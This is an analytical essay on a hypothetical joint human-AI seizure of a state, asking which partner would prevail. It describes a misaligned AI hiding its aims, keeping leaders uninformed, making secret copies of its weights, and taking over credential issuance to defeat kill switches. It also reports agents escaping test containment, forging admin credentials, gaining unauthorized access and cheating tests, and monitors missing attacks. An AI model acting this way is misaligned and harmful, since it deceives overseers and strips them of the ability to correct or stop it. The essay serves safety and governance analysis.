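# Which partner holds the decisive assets after a joint human-AI seizure of power

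## What a joint seizure of power is and what each partner brings

A joint seizure of power is a takeover of one or more states by a small group of people and an artificial intelligence (AI) system, neither of which could have succeeded alone. The idea combines the older worry that a few people might use AI to overthrow a government with the worry that an AI system might take power for its own ends. If both happen together, the people and the AI system share control of the new regime but have different aims, and at some point one may try to get rid of the other. Who would win depends a good deal on which of them by then controls the computers, passwords and troops, and which knows how everything runs.

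No joint human-AI seizure of power has happened, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of theory (mostly about partners whose interests diverge), analogies with past seizures of power, and the behaviour of current AI systems. Past plotters could not make thousands of copies of themselves overnight, as an AI might, and a model that misbehaves in a test is very different from one that helps to run a country. Any judgement about which partner would prevail is therefore very uncertain.

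### Coups with and without AI

In an ordinary coup, soldiers or other members of a country's elite use force, or threaten it, to take over the government. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The report starts from the fact that all rulers so far have needed other people. Soldiers have to fight or at least stay in barracks, civil servants have to carry out orders, and a workforce has to keep the economy going. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. But a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup where the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening.

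In an AI-enabled coup, AI does work that would otherwise require human supporters, so in the extreme case one person could stage it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that can control robots and that outperforms top human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies are the most likely to stage such a coup, and that established democracies are also at risk.

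The most visible of these is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. AI systems that replace human staff might never refuse an order, leak it or resign, as people can. This can come about without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's illustrations, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but no one settles which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders.

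Secret loyalties are harder to see. Here an AI system appears to serve its institution while covertly serving somebody else. A chief executive could have the company's AI workforce build such a loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the generation after that, until some descendant ends up inside military equipment. (How anyone might detect this is a technical problem in its own right.)

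The remaining factor is exclusive access, when only a handful of people can use the most capable systems. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them to the public. Once AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could mean an enormous gap in capability. Exclusive access also makes the other two factors worse, since people with the best AI can use it to plant loyalties that nobody else is equipped to find.

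### Weights, compute, keys and agents

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by adjusting these numbers over and over until its output is good enough. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computers can run the model.

A model also needs compute, the chips and data centres on which developers train and run it. A data centre is an immovable building that uses a great deal of electricity, and soldiers can surround it. Weights, by contrast, are a file, so two rivals can each have a complete copy.

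Keys are the passwords, cryptographic credentials and command codes that let their holder command a system. A drone that checks every order for a valid digital signature will carry out any order signed with the right key, no matter who signed it. Keys can be leaked and copied, just as weights can, but their owner can also cancel them if the owner still controls the system that recognizes them.

An agent is a running copy of a model that has a task and tools, such as an email account or the ability to execute programs, and works through the task without a person approving each step. One set of weights can be used to run as many agents as the compute allows. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies, if each were about as efficient as a human brain. Each would work all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with about 1,800 for an average American.

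"The AI" in a joint seizure of power is presumably many agents. Treating them as one partner makes sense as long as they pursue the same ends. Copies of the same weights plausibly would, but this assumption could fail if the copies spend months on different jobs under different instructions.

### Obedient AI, lone AI, and a partnership

People can mean at least three things when they talk about power and AI, and only one raises the question of which partner holds which assets.

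In the usual picture, the AI simply obeys the faction, the small group of people on the human side. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), the host Daniel Filan described the topic as "the threat of humans using AI to stage a coup", which treats the AI as a tool. Similarly, *how an ai company ceo could quietly take over the world* describes a chief executive who gains political power by using persuasive AI that is secretly loyal to that executive. Its writer had earlier drafted a military coup but dropped it, reasoning that an AI able to beat the army with robots could probably take power by less forceful means.

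People can fall out with each other in a world of obedient AI. In one of Forethought's stories, Dr. Nathan Reeves heads a centralized American AI project, and combat robots secretly loyal to him surround the White House when the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict. This conflict is between two humans, and Reeves wins it with the robots. Because an obedient AI's master controls whatever the AI controls, the AI has no assets of its own to weigh separately.

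*Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026) summarizes the standard scenario in which an AI seizes power alone. The AI has a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it is so far ahead of humanity that it can take power easily and resistance is hopeless. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI much smarter than humans would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and predicts human extinction if anyone builds one with anything like current methods. An AI in that position would have victims and might trick some people into helping it, but it would have no partner whose assets could matter to it.

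A joint seizure lies between these. The AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its human partners did not intend and would not accept, but it is too weak to take over by itself. Taylor borrows the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's distinction between "easy" power-seeking, where a plan is highly likely to succeed if the AI attempts it, and power-seeking where success is less likely. An AI without an easy plan could improve its odds a lot by helping someone who already commands an army. In return, the human faction gets a workforce that doesn't strike or leak.

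Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do allow for this possibility, in a few sentences of their introduction. People who had failed to align their AI without realizing it might attempt a coup with deceptively misaligned systems, that is, systems that behave as though they shared their users' aims. Such a coup might well succeed temporarily, Forethought grants, "until the deceptively misaligned AI systems seize power themselves." (Obviously misaligned systems would be less tempting accomplices.)

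That "until" treats the AI's victory over its partners as the natural outcome, and maybe it is. But an open break has to come first, when one partner tries to remove or overrule the other and each falls back on what it controls. The AI wins the break only if it holds a decisive asset, one that settles the matter before the faction can replace that asset or do without it. The same is true of the faction. If it can cut the power to every computer the AI runs on and then govern without the AI, it is in no danger of being the junior partner. Its position is much weaker if it would lose its army's communications and its tax revenue by cutting the power.

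### Why the usual estimates leave this out

Most writing on small groups and AI sets misalignment aside. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, for instance, opens by assuming that alignment is solved and AI reliably does what its operators want. This is a reasonable way to separate one danger from another, but it leaves out joint seizures of power.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), which Forethought's newsletter carried in November 2026, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, given superintelligence this century and solved alignment. The ranges around this figure are wide, and it combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The bigger problem here is that assuming solved alignment rules out a partnership with a misaligned AI. The 23% therefore includes no joint seizures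 in the sense used above, and their probability can't be found by adding to it or subtracting from it.

The human half of the estimate is more useful. Most of the risk involves a head of government. One of the two largest routes is a democratic head of government allying with a leading AI company, and the other is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. Routes in which a company leader acts alone come to only about 8%, mainly because, as nonplus explains, the company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. A misaligned AI inside that company would presumably face the same obstacle, and it would lack an ally at the top of the state.

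Some people doubt that human and AI takeovers are worth distinguishing. A footnote to *New 80k problem profile*, a post announcing an introduction to the subject from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, reports two such objections. The first is that most takeovers would involve both human and AI power-seeking, so it would be hard to tell the two kinds apart at the time. The second is that even if it later became clear who was in charge, most of the value of the future would be lost either way.

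The first complaint seems right and is a reason to study the mixed case directly. The second may be right about the very long run, but it matters less to an analyst watching an actual regime. A promise from the faction's leader, or pressure on that leader, is useful if the faction has the upper hand but could be worthless if the AI does.

### What each partner is usually said to hold

The human faction normally brings hardware, legitimacy and followers. Its members own the data centres or command the police and soldiers who can enter them. The AI's weights are stored on the company's machines, and the keys formally belong to particular executives and officials. Legitimacy is the widespread belief that someone has the right to be obeyed. A head of government gets some of it from the office, even while abusing it, and an AI system lacks this source of legitimacy because it holds no office.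 The followers are officers, officials and supporters who were not part of the plot but will act on the faction's behalf.

Followers matter because of the dependence on people that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that societies have stayed aligned with human interests only because economies, states and cultures needed human participation to function. They worry about what happens to ordinary people when that need disappears. In a joint seizure, the same need strengthens the human faction, at least if people will take orders from a human leader that they would refuse from a machine. This advantage may not last, since Forethought expects that AI could eventually replace even a coup's loyal supporters.

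The assets usually listed for the AI are operating knowledge, speed and control of automated systems. Operating knowledge means knowing how a ministry or a weapons network works from day to day, including the exceptions nobody wrote down. Whoever does the work builds it up. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person, and works 24 hours a day instead of eight, does 30 days of human thinking in one day. At a hundred times human speed, it does 300. Forethought, which made this calculation, adds that running copies faster on a fixed amount of compute means running fewer of them. Control of automated systems covers whatever the AI agents already operate, from payrolls to drones.

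These lists are preliminary, and their entries overlap more than they seem to. The company owns the data centre, but AI agents may be running its cooling and managing its logins. An executive may hold a key but need an agent to use it. The AI's speed depends entirely on the faction's electricity.

### An invented case

In the running example used here, the head of government of a democracy and the chief executive of its leading AI company decide to suspend the legislature and rule together. Forty ministers, officers and company engineers know the plan. They are few enough to keep it secret but far too few to run a country, so they rely on the company's AI. A single model family (a line of closely related models from the same developer) already runs the ministries and part of the drone force from three data centres. People still make up most of the army and operate most of the power grid.

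The two leaders mistakenly believe that the models are loyal to them. The models have aims that neither leader intended, and have gone along with the plan because it gives them wider access than any lawful government would have allowed.

The seizure succeeds, and each partner needed the other. The forty needed the AI because ministry officials could have refused to cooperate with them, and the AI needed the head of government because the army would otherwise have had no reason to stand aside. The case would be less interesting if the army and grid were fully automated, since the faction might then have nothing left to bargain with, or if nothing were automated, since the AI would then be an adviser that anyone could unplug. On the morning after the seizure, AI agents are issuing the government's orders and paying its soldiers, while human crews keep electricity flowing to all three data centres.

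## How to test whether a partner really controls an asset

One partner may own a machine while the other operates it, and a third party with a truck and some wire cutters may be able to put it out of action. Control of an asset is therefore several things at once. Four questions test whether an asset would be decisive in an open break:

1. Who can use the asset without the partner?
2. Who can deny it to the partner?
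3. How long would the partner need to replace it?
4. How long can each side last in the meantime?

In the invented case, AI agents pay the army's soldiers. The agents can keep paying them without the forty conspirators for as long as the data centres have electricity, but the forty can't pay anyone without the agents, at least at first. Either side can stop the payments, the agents by not making them and the forty by cutting the power.

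Suppose the faction would need six weeks to find clerks and pay the soldiers by hand. If the soldiers will serve for two months without pay, the faction can get through the delay and the payroll is not decisive. If they go home after three weeks, the payroll probably is decisive. But the AI also has to survive those three weeks, and it won't if the faction cuts its power on the first day and can keep it off.

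An asset is decisive if its holder can deny it to the other partner, the other partner would run out of time before finding a replacement, and the holder can survive until that happens. The last condition matters because each partner will be withholding something from the other at the same time.

### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) objected to calling anyone powerful without saying over whom, because he saw power as a property of a relation between two parties. A's power over B is the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and it equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants what A can provide and falls with how easily B could get it elsewhere, allowing for the drawbacks of doing so. Emerson left the exact function to be determined empirically, so we can use his account to tell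 whether a change would raise or lower A's power, but not to calculate that power.

His example is two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and so take turns. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. A now needs B less and slowly comes to dominate, even though neither child has changed and they may not understand what has happened. In a joint seizure, the new child could be a rival general willing to work with the AI. The faction would immediately lose power over the AI, even though it still had all its soldiers.

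The weaker side can restore the balance in four ways. It can want less of what the stronger side provides, or find another source. It can also make the stronger side want more from it (Emerson mainly has status and prestige in mind), or cut off the stronger side's alternatives, typically by forming a coalition with others in the same weak position. For example, a faction finds another source when it trains human clerks, and forms a coalition when it reaches an agreement with the rival general.

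Emerson points out that power becomes visible only when one side demands something that the other resists, so an outside observer can learn little from months of smooth cooperation about which partner would prevail. He also distinguishes equal power from no power, which can look alike from outside. Partners who depend heavily on each other can each have great power over the other.

Applying this definition to an AI takes care, because half of it concerns what the dependent side wants. A general who loses an army has lost nearly everything, but an AI that loses a data centre may lose very little if its aims don't require that particular copy to keep running. The evidence for the theory is also modest. Emerson reports two experiments in which people conformed to a group more when they had more invested in it and less when other groups accepted them. These results fit the theory, but the groups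 were very different from a government.

### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

A head of government who signs every order may still not control the decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss and a subordinate both investigate a set of possible projects, some of them very bad. The boss learns the projects' value with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the boss is informed, she chooses the project she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves whatever he suggests, because a project she chose herself might be much worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

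Suppose the faction's leaders understand one decision in ten and the AI agents understand nine in ten. The leaders then really make 10% of the decisions and the agents make 90% of the rest, or 81%, although the leaders sign them all. In the remaining 9%, nobody knows enough to propose anything.

Overload and urgency both shift control to the subordinate, because they leave the boss less time to investigate. Forty people trying to run a country would face a lot of both. Aghion and Tirole also show why a subordinate might keep the boss ignorant. Helping her investigate benefits him only if her favourite project would give him at least a fraction *e* of what he would get from his own. With *e* at 0.9, the AI gains by informing the leaders only if their choices would serve its aims at least 90% as well as its own would, and if the AI is badly misaligned, their choices would fall far short of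 that.

The right to overrule can also be too damaging to use. In one version of the model, the subordinate starts projects without asking, and the boss can stop them later, but she does so only when a project hurts her more than stopping it would. If overruling the AI would interrupt the army's supplies for a month, the leaders will tolerate a lot of harm from its decisions before they overrule it.

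I would not push the model too far, though, and neither should an analyst.

The model of real authority assumes that the subordinate's preferred project is at least somewhat good for the boss, so she can safely approve it. The leaders in the invented case sign because they don't know that their AI is misaligned. If they knew, they might refuse. Real authority is also a better guide to who can use an asset than to who can deny it to others. If the partners openly split, an AI that makes 81% of a government's decisions can still lose to a platoon that controls its electricity.

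### Keeping others out and letting them in

Economists have also used the power to shut someone out to explain why firms exist. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines ownership of an asset as the sole right to exclude others from using it, where this is the only right that ownership confers. Its example is a luxury yacht with a chef, a skipper and a rich customer. The chef could spend 100 on learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to the customer, and nobody else would pay for it.

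If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs an agreement with both the skipper and the customer. Three equal shares of 240 are 80 each, which is less than the 100 the chef would have to spend to learn the cuisine, so the chef doesn't learn it. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper has no bargaining power, because other skippers are easy to find and this one can no longer keep the chef and customer off the boat. The chef then gets half of 240, or 120, and learns the cuisine.

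A partner that contributes almost nothing to a joint seizure can therefore still matter a great deal, provided it can shut the other out of something essential. Hart and Moore also consider a case in which one person owns the yacht's galley and another owns its hull. Neither part is useful without the other, so each owner can stop the other from using the yacht. Similarly, if one partner holds a machine and the other holds the only password to it, an analyst should count the machine and password as one asset that neither partner can use alone.

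*Control over people* can follow from control over things. *The Firm as a Collection of Assets* (1991), a companion to Hart and Moore's work, starts from the fact that nobody can buy or sell human skill, and treats control of physical capital as the means by which one person influences another. An AI seems even more exposed to this kind of influence than a chef. A dismissed chef can cook somewhere else, but an AI without a computer can't do anything. (It can, however, have copies on computers that the faction doesn't know about.)

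The weakness of exclusion is that an owner usually has to let somebody in. In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argued that regulating access to a critical resource can motivate people better than giving them ownership, partly because access gives them power only if they make the right investment. *The Firm as a Dedicated Hierarchy* (Rajan and Zingales, 2000), which defines access as the ability to use the resource or work with it, is about the danger that people with access will take the resource and set up as rivals.

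In the paper's example, a watchmaker has a superior technique and two employees, Pietro and Ram. Each person working with her produces 1, while each person working with a stolen version of the technique produces 0.75. The town has room for only the most productive workshop. If both employees report to her directly, an employee who steals the technique has to leave alone. He would produce 0.75 against her 1 or more, so he stays. If Ram reports to Pietro, Ram has learned to work only with Pietro and leaves with him. Together they produce 1.5 and the watchmaker alone produces 1, so she loses her business to them even though their version of the technique is worse.

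AI agents placed between the forty conspirators and every ministry would be in Pietro's position. Whether they could win depends on who or what would follow them, and the leaders may never have had occasion to find out.

Power in a firm that depends on people's skills may not lie with its legal owners, as Rajan and Zingales (2001) point out in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*. Institutional investors in the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi discovered this too late. When they tried to cut the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, he left. The investors still owned the agency, but many key executives and some important clients went with him.

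### What is left when no court enforces ownership

Saatchi's investors could at least rely on a court to protect the agency's offices and bank accounts. A faction and an AI that have just overthrown a government could hardly sue each other, and no judge could make the winner comply. Some of these ideas apply better than others when no court can enforce ownership.

Dependence still applies without courts, because Emerson's definition doesn't rely on them. Real authority also still applies, because it rests on knowledge. Access probably becomes more important, because only practical obstacles now stop anyone from keeping what they have learned or copied. The watchmaker's problem in Rajan and Zingales already assumes weak property rights.

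After the seizure, a partner owns an asset only if it can in practice keep others from using it. A title deed to a data centre can't keep anyone out by itself, but a locked gate can if the guards obey the person who wants it locked, and so can a computer system that rejects everyone except the holder of a certain key.

Formal authority loses the most value after a seizure of power, but it doesn't become worthless. Emerson describes a dean who can make a professor hand in grades on time because the other professors support the demand. If the dean told the professor to polish the dean's car, the other professors would take their colleague's side. Authority in this sense is power backed by a coalition, and the coalition can last after the constitution has stopped working. An army may still obey a president's order after the courts have closed, if enough officers expect the others to obey. The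 analyst has to ask who would act on the order, and against whom.

### Dividing a joint value of 100

Most of the time the partners will be bargaining, even if neither calls it that. For example, they have to settle who appoints ministers and how much compute goes to the AI's own projects. Neither partner has a reason to accept less than it would have after a break, so these fallbacks affect the settlements long before any break occurs.

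Let the value of everything the partners can get by staying together be 100. The faction's fallback is *f* and the AI's is *a*. Cooperation then produces a surplus of 100 − *f* − *a* over what they would have separately. If each partner gets its fallback plus half the surplus, the faction's share is

*f* + (100 − *f* − *a*)/2 = (100 + *f* − *a*)/2.

With *f* = 30 and *a* = 10, the surplus is 60. The faction gets 30 + 30 = 60, and the AI gets 10 + 30 = 40.

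Raising the faction's fallback by 10 would give it another 5. Lowering the AI's fallback by 10 would do the same, so the power to deny an asset can be worth as much as the power to use one. The sizes of the fallbacks matter as well as the difference between them. Fallbacks of 10 and 10 give an even split, and so do 40 and 40, but if the partnership broke up, each partner would lose 40 in the first case and only 10 in the second, which makes the second partnership much easier to leave. If the two fallbacks add up to more than 100, at least one partner would do better alone under any division.

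The numbers in such a calculation will be rough. The four questions help estimate them, because a partner's fallback is what it could still use, minus anything the other partner could deny it for longer than the first could hold out.

### What a second faction or a second AI changes

The formula covers only two partners. To see the effect of a substitute, economists often use the Shapley value, introduced by Lloyd Shapley in 1953. Sergiu Hart's *Shapley Value* (2008) describes it as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects in a game with several players. (This is not the Hart who wrote with Moore, though Hart and Moore also use the Shapley value.) A player's Shapley value is the value its arrival adds when the players join one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

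Suppose one AI could form a regime with either of two factions, F1 and F2. A regime needs the AI and at least one faction, and a second faction adds nothing. There are six possible orders:

| Order of arrival | Whose arrival makes the regime possible |
|---|---|
| AI, F1, F2 | F1 |
| AI, F2, F1 | F2 |
| F1, AI, F2 | AI |
| F2, AI, F1 | AI |
| F1, F2, AI | AI |
| F2, F1, AI | AI |

The AI completes the regime in four of the six possible orders of joining, so its share is 2/3. Each faction gets 1/6. With only one faction, it and the AI would each get 1/2, so adding a rival reduces the first faction's share by two thirds. Actual bidding could leave the factions with even less, because each would rather accept very little than be left out.

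With one faction and two interchangeable AIs, the result is reversed, so the faction gets 2/3 and each AI gets 1/6. This holds only if either AI could replace the other. Two copies of the same model would be poor substitutes if both would take the same side, and a rival model that needs a year to learn the ministries' work is no substitute during a break that lasts a month. The number of separate AI systems a faction could turn to therefore has to be established from evidence.

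The two factions could also bargain as one, which would raise their combined share from 1/3 to 1/2. This is a numerical example of Emerson's coalition of the weak. The same arithmetic applies to two AIs that could reach an understanding with each other.

### Broken promises and hidden fallbacks

These calculations assume that the partners keep their bargains. A faction that promises an AI 40 out of 100 may keep its promise only until it has trained enough clerks to replace the AI, and the faction can't be sure the AI will keep its promises either. Because fallbacks can shift a lot over the years, a partner that expects to become weaker may prefer to fight now, even though both would gain from a bargain they could trust.

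The calculations also assume that both sides know the fallbacks, and Hart and Moore likewise assume that the parties have the same information when they bargain. Suppose the faction believes that the AI's fallback is 10 and offers it 40, as above, but the AI has secretly secured enough computers elsewhere to raise its fallback to 50. The AI then does better by breaking with the faction than by accepting the offer. If the faction had known the AI's true fallback, it would have offered 60 and kept 40, and both partners would have been better off than after a break.

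In the invented case, the two leaders think the models are loyal, so they don't know that they have anything to bargain over. A fallback of 30 might in theory entitle them to 60, but they are unlikely to demand concessions from models they regard as tools.

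## Computers, model weights and access keys

In the invented case, the faction's soldiers can reach all three data centres, the company's disks hold the weights, a few executives have the master passwords, and the company decides when to train the next model. Each of these assets gives the faction less control than it seems to, especially once AI agents do most of the company's work. Leaders who regard an AI as a tool will probably still assume, with some reason, that they can turn it off whenever they like.

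### Data centres and the off switch

Whoever holds a data centre can turn it off. Soldiers can cut the grid connection, stop the backup generators and wait for the batteries to run down, and software cannot restore the power. They can also wipe the machines and install something else. But they may not be able to tell what the machines were doing, or to read the disks if somebody else has the encryption keys. Holding a data centre is therefore much more useful for denying it to the other partner than for taking over its work.

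Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies can turn off individual servers, but that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull." The faction in the invented case could shut down its AI more easily, because the AI runs from three known buildings. Even so, its soldiers would have to take all three at about the same time, perhaps using communications that the AI manages.

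The bigger problem is that destroying the AI would also stop the ministries' orders, the soldiers' pay and part of the drone force. The faction can still lose the country if the soldiers go home before it can pay them by hand.

As a rough calculation, suppose that leaving a defiant AI in place would do the faction harm *H*, that losing its services would be a loss of *C*, and that the three data centres contain every working copy with probability *p*. If missing a copy means that the shutdown prevents none of the harm, cutting the power makes sense only when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. With *H* at 50 and *C* at 30, the faction has to be more than 60% sure that there are no other copies. If a surviving copy would also retaliate, doing further harm of 20, the expected benefit falls to 50*p* − 20(1 − *p*), which exceeds 30 only if *p* is above about 71%.

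Assuming total failure is too pessimistic, since a copy on a few rented machines couldn't run a drone force. But *C* will tend to rise as the ministries rely more on the AI. Once *C* passes 50, cutting the power would leave the faction worse off even if it were certain that no other copies existed, and an AI that knew this could ignore the threat.

A faction can also shut down only some of the data centres. If two of three could run the essential services, closing the other would do the regime little harm and might cut the AI's computing power by a third. The closure would serve as a warning, but the AI would also learn from it that its partners had stopped trusting it, and would have time to prepare.

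Cutting the power doesn't delete the weights, so the same model, with the same aims, will load when the electricity comes back. To govern with AI but without this partner, the faction needs different weights, such as those of an older model, a competitor's model or a newly trained one.

### If copies are running elsewhere

An AI with copies outside the faction's territory would survive the loss of all three buildings. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study published by the American research organization RAND, examines an extreme version of this problem, in which an AI has spread around the world, can keep running without human maintainers and threatens a catastrophe. It considers three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and without other countries' help.

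One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong fields would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Nobody knows how much damage they would do, because buildings block part of the pulse. Metal siding without windows reduces the field about tenfold, and large computing facilities may be among the better-protected buildings. The pulse could also badly damage the power grid, which would hurt people as well as the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike.

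Another option is to shut down the internet, to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. The most practical target may be the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organizations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network looks even less practical, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to organize a hunt for it without the internet.

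The last response is to use other software against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI that would find the rogue system and remove it. The hunters might have a large advantage, because they could have entire data centres to themselves while the rogue AI had to search for machines to run on. But a hunter might lose if it were tightly restricted, and giving it enough freedom to win might let it escape control too.

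Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide. The software options look somewhat more promising than the others but are speculative. He recommends that governments coordinate and plan before a crisis, and stresses that preventing one matters most.

The study deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, which Vermeer suggests would probably work better where the targets are known. A faction has this easier option only while it knows where every copy of the AI is. If it loses track, it needs help from foreign governments that may not recognize it as its country's government.

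### Why nobody can take back a leaked file

Hart and Moore define ownership as the right to exclude others from using an asset. Because model weights are a file, ownership in this sense lasts only until someone makes an unauthorized copy. After that, the owner can still run the model but can't stop others from running it, and has no way to find out how many more copies exist.

A leak of the weights mainly hurts the faction, which wanted exclusive possession so that it could deny the AI a future elsewhere. The leak gives the AI a fallback, even if the AI had nothing to do with it. A foreign government that stole the weights could run the model on its own machines. It would then be a possible new partner for the AI but not for the faction, like the third child in Emerson's example, who is a new playmate for only one of the other two.

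A leaked copy is worth less than the original system, though. It needs computers to run on, and it slowly falls behind as developers train better models. It also lacks the accounts, tools and records that the agents in the ministries use every day, so the AI would survive as a model but would no longer be running a government.

An AI can't simply decide to copy itself, either. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model normally can't read its own weights, even though they determine what it writes. But an agent that can execute commands on the machine where the weights file is stored can copy it like any other file and start a new instance. Whether the AI can copy itself therefore depends largely on which agents have access to that machine. In the invented case, the AI manages many of the company's systems, so at least some of its agents presumably do.

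### Escapes and self-copying in 2026

By late 2026, there was public evidence that agents can escape their developers' containment. The most serious case happened at OpenAI in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in an internal security test got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal team had noticed unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't appreciate how significant these signs were.

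The agents were mainly trying to cheat on their tests. Some refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. An AI partner made up of many copies might therefore split during an open break with the human faction, which would help the faction.

Anthropic found similar behaviour, on a smaller scale, when it reviewed its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. The models could reach the internet because a third party had misconfigured the test environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which it deliberately gave a Claude model internet access and the model took unauthorized actions there. In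 all these tests, Claude was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In one response from the US Congress, Rep. Lieu's office (2026) published *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* the same month.

In these incidents the agents reached machines that were off limits, but the companies don't describe a model copying its own weights to another machine. The best evidence on copying comes from an experiment at Palisade Research. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a test server, copy a model onto it and get the copy running. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts (81%). Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, had succeeded in 2 of 36. Both copied another developer's freely available model, since outside users can't access the weights of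 commercial ones.

A much smaller open model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 16 of 48 attempts. In a separate trial, it spread from one machine to three more, across three continents, in two hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first instruction.

The targets were easy, however. The researchers had built each one with a single known type of flaw and no defences, and they told the agent where to find it. Few servers on the internet have suitable chips, so finding vulnerable ones would probably be the main difficulty outside the laboratory. The most capable models also need far more hardware than the small ones that spread in this experiment. But an AI that already ran a company's data centres would have less need to break into other computers.

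Air and colleagues tested whether models could copy themselves, not whether they were inclined to. They note that the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-copying in its evaluations, although the models' measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. These findings don't show that a particular AI has hidden copies. But an analyst would be unwise to set *p* very high just because nobody has found one, particularly if AI agents did the searching. Each copy in the experiment took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder.

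### Who issues the keys

A key works only as long as some system accepts it. Large organizations usually have a central service that issues credentials and keeps the list of valid ones, which every other system relies on. Whoever runs this service can create new keys and cancel old ones, including a chief executive's master password.

People can run the service that issues credentials when an organization has a few hundred employees. This is harder with millions of AI agents, which may need new credentials for every task, and the natural solution is to let AI approve the requests. AI may also manage the digital vault where the organization stores its keys. Good security practice includes rotating keys, which means routinely replacing old ones in case someone has stolen them. If AI agents do this, they could one day fail to renew the executives' access, and the executives might not notice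 until they needed it.

The July incident shows how hard it can be to take keys back. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI's security team blocked one route and removed exposed credentials, then rebuilt the affected service. By July 8 the agents had internet access again. On July 13 they obtained a key that let them forge administrator credentials, and on July 19 they gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI noticed that day and started to shut down the tests. It later quarantined the weights of the main model responsible. OpenAI could recover because its staff still controlled the machines and could use other systems to investigate. A government whose only administrators were the agents under suspicion would find recovery much harder.

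Many proposed off switches for AI also rely on keys. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips stop working without a valid licence. Axios describes both ideas, which could let the faction stop an AI without sending soldiers. But whoever issues the credentials or licences controls the switch, so an AI that runs the issuing office could use it against the faction.

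AI monitors don't fully solve the problem. When Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 simulated attacks, the monitor missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Axios also reports that OpenAI tells staff to pause an agent after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This rule is sensible, but it only works if staff receive the alert, and in a joint regime the AI might control the channel that carries it.

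Humans can also fail to keep access keys secure. Tom's Hardware reported that outsiders had gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model with the help of information from a data breach. In a joint seizure, a third party might gain access the same way, without help from either partner.

The faction's best protection is probably a set of master keys that has never touched a network the AI administers. Someone has to test these keys occasionally. If the faction has no working master keys, soldiers in the data centre can still erase the machines and start again with new keys, but they will lose everything on the disks. If that includes the payroll records, paying soldiers by hand may take much longer than the faction planned.

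### Ukraine's warheads and Moscow's codes

A government has owned hardware without the keys before. When Ukraine became independent in 1991, it had about 1,900 Soviet strategic nuclear warheads on its soil, then the world's third-largest stock. About 1,240 were on 176 intercontinental missiles, and the rest were for heavy bombers. Ukraine began administering the bases in 1992, but Moscow kept the launch codes and ran the command system that transmitted them. Electronic locks were meant to stop anyone without the codes from using the weapons.

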